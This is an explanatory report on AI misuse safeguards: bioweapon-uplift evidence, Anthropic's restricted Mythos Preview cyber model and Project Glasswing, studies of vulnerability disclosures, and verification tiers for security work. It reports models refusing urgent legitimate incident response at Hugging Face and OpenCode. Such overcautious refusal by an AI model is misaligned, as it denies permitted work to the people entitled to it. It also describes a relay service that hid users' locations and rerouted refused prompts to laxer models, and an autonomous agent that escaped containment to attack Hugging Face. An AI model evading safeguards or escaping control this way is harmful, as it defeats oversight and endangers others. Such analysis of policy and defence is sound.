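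In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group without it. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped more novices finish, but so few people finished in either group that it can't rule out a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

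Four months later, in its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reached the more alarming conclusion that without safeguards its newest model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. It also judged that the model had not reached the company's next risk threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These findings are compatible because they concern different people and different models. The novices in the trial needed practical skill, such as keeping cells alive, which is hard to learn from a chatbot. A state programme already employs people with that skill and is more likely to lack time or specialist judgement about what to try next. Anthropic says its models now give ordinary drug researchers some of both. The models also changed a great deal in a year. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible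 efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic's own tests in 2025 found its older models couldn't yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, which agrees with the trial.

The two findings differ in the strength of their evidence. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised experiment and counted who succeeded. Anthropic's judgement about well-resourced actors rests on its own assessments, which for Mythos 5.1 included expert attempts to elicit dangerous help, automated tests and a planning exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. None of this shows what a weapons programme would achieve in a laboratory, and testing that directly would be unethical. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models. Batalis told TIME that researchers have plenty of data on real cyberattacks but nothing comparable for biological risks.

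If Anthropic is right that well-resourced actors are the main concern, blocking questions about giraffes and mitochondria does very little good, because such actors already know basic biology. The case for filtering advanced virology and molecular design is much stronger. So is the case for checking who is asking, although a state laboratory can appear legitimate when it applies for access.

### Accounts closed without proof of intent

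Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes five cases in which the users were working scientists. Their projects concerned toxins and dangerous viruses, including bird flu. Anthropic closed their accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic did not name the scientists or their countries, partly because exposing them could put them in danger.

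Anthropic considered more than the subject of the research. In each case it suspected either a link to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, or a deliberate effort to conceal location and identity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. Evading the country restriction breaks Anthropic's terms whatever the research is for, so the company could have closed such an account without deciding whether its owner was building a weapon. Concealment is weak evidence of a weapons plan, because a vaccine researcher in a barred country would also have to hide their location to use Claude.

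In May 2026, one scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The research would have made the virus more harmful, which some legitimate vaccine studies also do. Claude's biology classifier blocked the request. Anthropic found that a military research institute would do the work, although the application described the researchers as civilians. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

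The bird flu case better illustrates what filters can achieve. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reported that a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers kept the researcher off Anthropic's more capable models, and by Anthropic's own estimate the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Falling back to weaker models is supposed to have roughly this effect.

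Outside experts who saw the report before publication went further than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, and called for limiting such models to trusted researchers. Anthropic conceded that the cases couldn't show that anyone would ever use these abilities to make a weapon. Reuters reported some scepticism about the findings. The scientists, institutions and techniques have not been disclosed, so outsiders have little means of telling whether the five projects Anthropic stopped were for weapons, vaccines or some of each.

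Anthropic may not have stopped all of them, either. The chikungunya request came through an intermediary service that disguised the user's location and, when Claude refused a prompt, sent it to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator later got back in under new identities.

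## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given only to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans for a general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It gave the model to selected companies and nonprofits through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that blocked only certain subjects, such as biology.

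Anthropic didn't set out to build a hacking tool. *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability with code, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its weak points. Removing that skill would presumably have been hard to do without making the model worse at programming. So Anthropic withheld the model's other uses too, although its reason for the restriction concerned only cybersecurity.

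Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had fixed the flaws in all three examples before Anthropic described them.

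A draft blog post had already leaked from Anthropic's website system, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes its warning that coming models would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the launch a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over hypothetical misuse, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws in software already in use, which its partners could work on fixing during the delay.

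### The organisations that got it

Anthropic named itself and eleven other organisations as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model on their own code and on open-source software.

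The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It again published no list of names. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new member had to meet security requirements, and each maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong, while Glasswing had reached about 200.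 In October Anthropic merged it into a larger, tiered programme for vetted security professionals.

### How far ahead the model was

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites results from two government bodies that tested the model independently. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to attack.

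The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench, a test in which models must write working attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, higher than three models released after it: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7), Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1) and GLM-5.2 (21.4), from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and said it was simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The government tests don't fully test this claim, because they mostly measured how well the model exploits flaws rather than how well it finds them. Mozilla's results are more relevant. Using Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos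 found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. This is evidence against Schneier's claim, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Mythos Preview's lead shrank in less than four months after Anthropic announced it. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 on ExploitBench and completed a 32-step simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Mythos Preview had completed apparently the same attack in three of ten attempts.

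### What access did for the partners

Mosk's study, a preprint from November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure what Glasswing achieved. Software flaws that become public are normally entered in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue that records whose product has the flaw and often who found it. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, combined all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 with 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

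He compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that couldn't get the model. He counted each firm's newly disclosed flaws in every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and fitted this equation:

log(1 + flaws) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more flaws than Lenovo. The month effect removes anything that changed for all the firms at once. β then measures the extra growth at firms with access. This difference-in-differences design depends on the assumption that, without Mythos Preview, disclosures would have grown in the same proportion at firms with and without access.

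Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means access multiplied disclosures by e^0.784, or about 2.2. For the average partner, which had disclosed 29 flaws a month, he estimates that access added about 36 a month.

Several of his checks support the result. When he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect vanished. Chinese disclosures rose after the launch, from 157 to 193 a month, so the gap didn't come from China hiding flaws. Adding Russian firms changed almost nothing, but the nine in the sample had disclosed only 10 flaws between them, too few to have much effect.

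Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose about two and a half times. Most of the extra flaws seem to have been newly found, because the median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. If firms had been clearing out old reports, that time would have risen. The partners' own security teams found about 4 published flaws per firm each month before they had access and 32 afterwards.

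Mythos Preview's share of the increase is less certain, and the estimate changes a good deal depending on the comparison used. The last two figures here are Mosk's coefficients converted into percentages.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | about 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk picked out by name | about 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 63% |
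| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about 40% |

The adjustment for Opus 4.6 matters because Anthropic barred Chinese firms from all its models, including those it sold to the public, so part of the gap probably comes from partners using the public models. The adjustment may be too large, though, because many partners were already trying Mythos Preview in March, and this calculation counts some of what they found then as Opus's work.

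The 26 non-Chinese firms resemble the partners more closely than the Chinese firms do, but the result of comparing them with the partners is statistically uncertain. That comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations with access, which would hide part of the effect. It seems safe to say that access led the partners to disclose more flaws. "More than doubled" describes the gap with Chinese firms, and Mythos Preview probably doesn't account for all of it.

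Mosk also looked for a backlog of repairs and didn't find one. Partners took about as long as before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outsiders' discoveries. Linux distributors, which had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for the partners' flaws in a median of one day. But firms usually announce a flaw when they have a fix, so these figures exclude flaws still awaiting repair.

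### Outside researchers moved to other code

Big software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These researchers didn't get Mythos Preview, but they now had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, all people or teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of each one's work that year was on the partners' code.

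A researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than one who hadn't worked on it at all, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. If this is right, firms outside Glasswing gained a little from it, because skilled people who had been searching Microsoft's code started searching theirs.

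The change was smaller than the percentages suggest, because most of these researchers report very little in any given month. For the 981 who had mainly studied the partners' code, the drop amounted to about one flaw per researcher every two years. Some of the drop may have begun earlier, since their reports on the partners' code were already falling gradually during 2025. The study doesn't measure their income, so a researcher who kept finding flaws may still have earned less.

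Outsiders as a whole reported roughly three times as many flaws to the partners as before. Most of the increase came from people who had no credits in 2024. They had no direct access to Mythos Preview unless they worked for a member, so better public models may have helped many of them. This is another reason not to attribute the whole rise in disclosures to Mythos Preview.

### Attackers exploited a smaller share, but no fewer flaws

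Announcing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install the fix, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. To check, Mosk used two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency and one by the security company VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, which in Mosk's study are flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication.

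The number of exploited flaws didn't detectably change, so the lower share isn't evidence of a large gain in safety. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk says the share fell because of dilution. For example, if firms publish 500 flaws and attackers exploit 7 of them, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then publish 1,100 and attackers still exploit 7, the share drops to 0.6%.

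He calls even the lower share only suggestive, because exploitation is rare and observers are slow to notice attacks on Chinese products. In the three-month comparison, only eight flaws in Chinese products counted as exploited, compared with 59 for the partners, and the fall was no longer statistically significant. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners but not a moderate change in either direction.

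The dilution is still mildly good news. The extra flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and researchers kept publishing demonstration attacks in step with the disclosures, but there is no sign that attackers used the extra flaws in the first few months. Any benefit from finding flaws before attackers do may also take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of that period's zero-days before the launch.

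### Having access and restricting it are different things

Mosk compared firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that didn't. Judging the restriction would require comparing Glasswing with a world in which Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Microsoft and Google would have had it in that world too, and would presumably have found much the same flaws. The rise in their disclosures is therefore good evidence that the model helps defenders, but little evidence of whether keeping it from others was wise.

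A general release would also have given the model to smaller firms and outside researchers, who would probably have found more flaws to fix, and to criminals, who would have found an unknown number of flaws to exploit. Attacks on the partners stayed roughly level while attackers, as far as anyone knows, did not have the model. Mosk's data fit two explanations. The restriction may have prevented a wave of attacks, or attackers may already have lacked the time and staff to use all the flaws they knew about.

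Even his comparison with China is weaker evidence about Glasswing than it seems. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms from every Claude model, so a general release under those terms would not have given them Mythos Preview either. The gap is therefore largely a result of the ownership rule.

The firms also weren't a random sample, because Anthropic picked some of the largest software makers in the world, which have big security teams and a lot of old code to search. A hospital or a small software company might get much less out of the same model. Mosk's paper is also a single-author preprint, and other economists may well dispute his choices, especially his use of Chinese router makers as a stand-in for what Apple would have done.

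### 129,000 flaws, mostly out of sight

Glasswing members have also found many more flaws than they have announced. On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical.

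These figures come from Anthropic, which says they are probably undercounts because they come from only some of the partners. But outsiders can't inspect most of the flaws, and those that have been verified haven't necessarily been fixed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra public disclosures a month across the 13 firms it covers. Some of the difference between that estimate and Anthropic's figures is harmless, since Glasswing had about 200 members by then, and a flaw in a bank's internal system would rarely get a public catalogue entry. The rest could be flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

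Anthropic publishes a ledger of what it has found in open-source projects, and critics have concentrated on that. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these totals:

| Anthropic's open-source ledger, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
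| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck also counted 442 entries in the public catalogue that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026.

However, the ledger is a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified. The ledger covers open-source projects, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Anthropic has also been slow to update it. Garrity (2026), who follows the project for VulnCheck, noted that Anthropic published the ledger on 22 May and left it unchanged until about September.

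Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Early on, Anthropic had a decent excuse for withholding the technical details of flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Defenders usually keep a flaw private for about 90 days or until there is a fix. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't publish more totals, such as how many flaws each partner has repaired.

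### More reports than volunteers can handle

A large company can assign more staff when a model finds 500 flaws in its product, but many open-source projects depend on a few people, some of them unpaid. These maintainers had already been receiving poor AI-written bug reports before Glasswing began.

To avoid adding to that pile, Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduced each problem, judged its severity and checked for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers. These checks took time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that, as of late May, scans of more than 1,000 projects had turned up 6,202 suspected flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic and six security firms had examined 1,752 of them. The company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

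Of the 1,752 reported flaws that people examined, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. More than a quarter were real but less serious than rated, which matters to volunteers deciding what to fix in their spare time.

The Indian Express reported that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took about two weeks on average to patch. Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws had become easier than fixing them, and it partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort the reports. Partners have also used Mythos Preview to write patches, although someone still has to decide whether each patch is safe to install.

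VulnCheck argues that Anthropic's open-source scanner has since moved the work of checking onto maintainers. VulnCheck's best example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project's maintainers had to read all 34 published reports, and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are correct. Both figures could be accurate if curl is an unusual project or if its maintainers define a vulnerability more strictly, because a bug can be real without giving an attacker anything useful.

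The restriction both eased and worsened the shortage of reviewers. Because Anthropic controlled the model, it could slow its reports when maintainers asked, which thousands of unconnected users wouldn't have done. But a project without access received a list of problems and couldn't use the same model to fix them. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for access through a separate programme.

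### Those left outside

Anthropic's test for membership favoured very widely used software. A company that makes booking software for 300 clinics could not show that an attack on it would affect 100 million people. It could buy Claude Security, a commercial scanner that runs on the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing still helps such a company indirectly, because the company almost certainly uses Windows or Linux, but nobody with Mythos Preview is searching the company's own code.

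A member that finds a widespread problem can also warn others if its contract allows it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). He urged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Some partners, including Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, published their experiences.

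Banks had particular reason to worry. Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest banks about the model's risks, and the governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". JPMorganChase was the only bank on Anthropic's public list. Other banks may have been among the unnamed members, so a bank without access could not tell from the list whether its competitors had it.

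Foreign governments had to negotiate with Anthropic, a private American company, for access to the model. UK AISI tested it early. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly due to get access but was still discussing terms when Anthropic expanded the scheme in June.

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that countries without their own developers can lose it overnight, citing the June 2026 US export-control order on Anthropic's later models. They want such countries to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a backup. They also note that most successful break-ins still rely on basic failures, such as default passwords and unpatched software.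 A government left out of Glasswing would probably gain more for now by fixing those.

Chinese and Russian firms couldn't join Glasswing. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities in places it doesn't serve. A Huawei or Lenovo subsidiary in Europe is therefore barred. The rule predates Glasswing by seven months, so Anthropic didn't write it for Mythos Preview.

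That exclusion also harms people outside China. Most of the Chinese products that attackers exploit are routers and cameras from makers such as TOTOLINK and Tenda, and criminals combine them into large networks of infected devices. These devices are in homes and offices in many countries, and their owners would be safer if somebody searched the software for flaws with a better tool.

There is also a serious argument for withholding the model from Chinese firms. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. A Chinese firm that used Mythos Preview on its routers would have to tell the state about each flaw, quite possibly before customers had a fix. It could also use the model to look for flaws in other companies' products. Instead of giving these firms the model, Anthropic could have scanned their products itself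 and reported what it found, much as it does for open-source projects.

### A head start, and who chose the runners

Anthropic's main argument for selective access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have similar models. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and once a defender has fixed one and users have installed the fix, an attacker with the same model can't do much with it. In June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that no developer, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. If both statements were right, a few months of exclusive use by the makers of the most common software could prevent a lot of harm, and there was no safe way to include everyone.

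The argument is strongest for widely used software that updates itself, such as a browser. It is weaker for a hospital machine or a factory controller that nobody will patch for years, because attackers are likely to exploit an announced flaw before the owner fixes it. The value of a head start also depends on the repairs made during it. Most of the findings are still not public, so it isn't possible to say how much of the advantage the partners used.

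The obvious objection is that a private company decided whose software would become safer first. Anthropic chose the largest American technology firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic was in effect selling protection against the kind of model it was warning about. None of this makes the choice of partners wrong. If the goal is to protect as many people as possible quickly, Microsoft and Apple belong near the top of the list. An order for the next few hundred companies would be harder to defend, and Anthropic has never published one.

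Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, although no government ordered it. A government imposing such a control would normally have to publish the rule, and a company that lost out could often appeal or go to court, whereas an organisation that Anthropic left out could only ask again.

Anthropic seems to have recognized part of this problem. Its April announcement suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for such work. By October, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing applicants for the least restricted access. This gave an elected government some say in who got access, but it also meant that a power company in Brazil might need approval from US officials, who have no duty to protect Brazilians.

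## Cyber filters on public models and verified access for security professionals

Most security professionals never got access to Claude Mythos Preview and had to use publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI put safety classifiers on those models to stop criminals from hacking with them, but the classifiers also blocked some security professionals. Both companies run verified-access programmes that relax the classifiers for vetted users.

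*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a minor case from April 2026. Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change to code. He got an error message about "violative cyber content" and a link to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had launched that month along with Claude Opus 4.7.

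### Why the filters hit defenders

Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test whether its patient records are safe. The testers list the machines they can reach from the internet, look for one with a flaw, write code that exploits it and see how far into the network that gets them. A thief would do much the same, but would then copy the records instead of writing a report. The main difference is that the hospital agreed to the test, and a classifier has no good way to check that, since anyone can claim to have permission.

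Analysing malicious software raises the same problem. An analyst removing a virus from a company's computers may have to show the model the virus's code and ask how it works, and a criminal who wanted to improve the virus would start by asking the same thing.

A request to attack something can have a defensive purpose. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues that getting a model to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). The maintainers of curl rejected many of the reports from Anthropic's scanner, and they might have saved some time if each report had included a working exploit. But attackers want working exploits too, and Anley doesn't think anyone can cleanly separate offensive requests from defensive ones.

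Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI makes attackers more dangerous mainly by speeding up every stage of an attack and reducing the resources they need, more than by producing exploits in bulk. If so, blocking only exploit writing wouldn't be enough. A useful filter would also have to cover the more mundane steps, which look most like ordinary computer administration, so it would inevitably block more honest users.

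### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted users models with fewer restrictions on security work. The company made two models for it, first GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it launched on 7 May 2026. OpenAI restricted access to its cyber model in a fairly similar way to Anthropic with Mythos. A month before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mocked Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an AI-written news report.

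GPT-5.5-Cyber was the programme's top tier, which users could join only by invitation. AlgeriaTech News reports that it allowed malware analysis, simulated intrusions, attacks by a company's staff on its own systems, and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). At every level, OpenAI still blocked help with stealing passwords or writing malware. By May the programme had reportedly grown to thousands of verified defenders and hundreds of teams. Glasswing had about 50 members at the time, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because most of OpenAI's verified users didn't have its least restricted model.

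Verification for one model doesn't guarantee access to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the top level on its cyber risk scale. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, which must have left out many defenders who had already verified their identities.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first offered one level of reduced safeguards, and only on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the program with Project Glasswing and divided it into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The table gives the rules as of early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

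| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |
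| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Users don't need approval to have a public model review code, fix known problems or look for flaws in their own source code. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. Help Net Security reports that the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware, remain blocked even for members with Red Team Access.

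Defense Access is much easier to get than a place in Glasswing was. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, which carries the company's announcement in Spanish, lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms among those eligible. The firm that makes booking software for 300 clinics was too small for Glasswing but could reasonably apply for Defense Access.

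Red Team Access requires more evidence. Applicants must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A testing firm can qualify with one recent credit in its own name in the CVE catalogue, or with a recognised accreditation. A small firm that has neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work. Freelance testers can't join this tier.

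In the October version of its rules, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic also says it is more cautious about firms whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies, since these customers could put the model to other uses. It considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. These worries are sensible, but Anthropic doesn't name the countries or the kinds of firm it would refuse, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

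The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they may lawfully test the systems involved and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic's rules don't specify whether officials can veto an applicant. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. Foreign organisations can apply, and Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more of them eligible. It also says that most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, so a foreign electricity company can probably do most of its defensive work without a review by US officials. It would go through such a review if it wanted its own staff to use Claude to attack the grid's control systems in tests.

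### What the tiers let through

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. In each tier, the model attempted ten challenges five times each, for a total of 50 trials. Help Net Security reported the results in the first three rows below, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) added the success rate without safeguards.

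| Arrangement | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | not applicable | 67.6% |

Red Team Access seems to remove the restriction almost completely for authorised attacks. The model completed as many challenges as it would have with no filter, and it failed the other 16 trials because the work was too hard. A professional tester with no approval gets no help from Opus 5.5 with this kind of job. One with Defense Access gets only a little, and may discover this only halfway through the job.

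The benchmark consists of the kind of operation that Anthropic meant Defense Access to stop, so the filter was mostly working as intended when it blocked 46 of the tasks (92%). The test didn't measure how often Defense Access users get refusals when doing the work the tier is for, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in. Anthropic says approved users may still meet refusals for permitted work, but it hasn't said how often. Finding out would require running the same experiment with 50 defensive tasks.

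The four completed trials might all come from repeated attempts at one easy challenge, in which case they would be little evidence about the others. Even so, they mean that an impostor who got Defense Access could sometimes finish an attack. The ten challenges also didn't trigger any of the blocks that remain under Red Team Access, so this test doesn't show how much more Specialized Access allows in practice.

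### Refusals during a real attack

The filters attracted wide attention in July 2026, after an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped containment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack data, the leading American models refused to help because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the staff used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders needed stronger models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". His company distributes open models, so he had reason to favour that conclusion.

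OpenCode, an open-source programming platform, had a similar problem. Hackers stole its keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services and attacked it continuously for two days, according to its co-founder Dax Raad. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays an Axios report from October, says that the models helped with the investigation at first but began refusing when OpenCode's team uploaded code that might be malicious. The team could continue only after OpenAI gave it special access.

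These two cases are the best evidence that the filters can do harm, because the victims urgently needed help and had a clearly legitimate purpose. OpenAI gave both victims access once they had its attention. But Hugging Face is famous in the industry, and a town council under attack on a Saturday night might wait much longer.

### Researchers who say they changed models

In late July several security researchers described how the restrictions had affected their work, and Begeek summarized their accounts under a headline about OpenAI and Anthropic driving researchers away. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily, even inside the verified-access programmes. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards models such as GLM, which they can run on their own computers without anyone's approval. An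 unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that for people outside Anthropic's programme, the tools became nearly useless as soon as they detected security work.

The other accounts support the headline less well. Paolo Stagno is the technology chief of CrowdFense, which trades in undisclosed software flaws. He finds the vetting programmes patronising, but his team still uses frontier models for reverse engineering. It uses local models to find flaws and write exploits because it doesn't want a valuable flaw to leak from somebody else's servers or end up in training data. That concern would apply even if the public models had no filters. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, and prefers to find the flaws himself.

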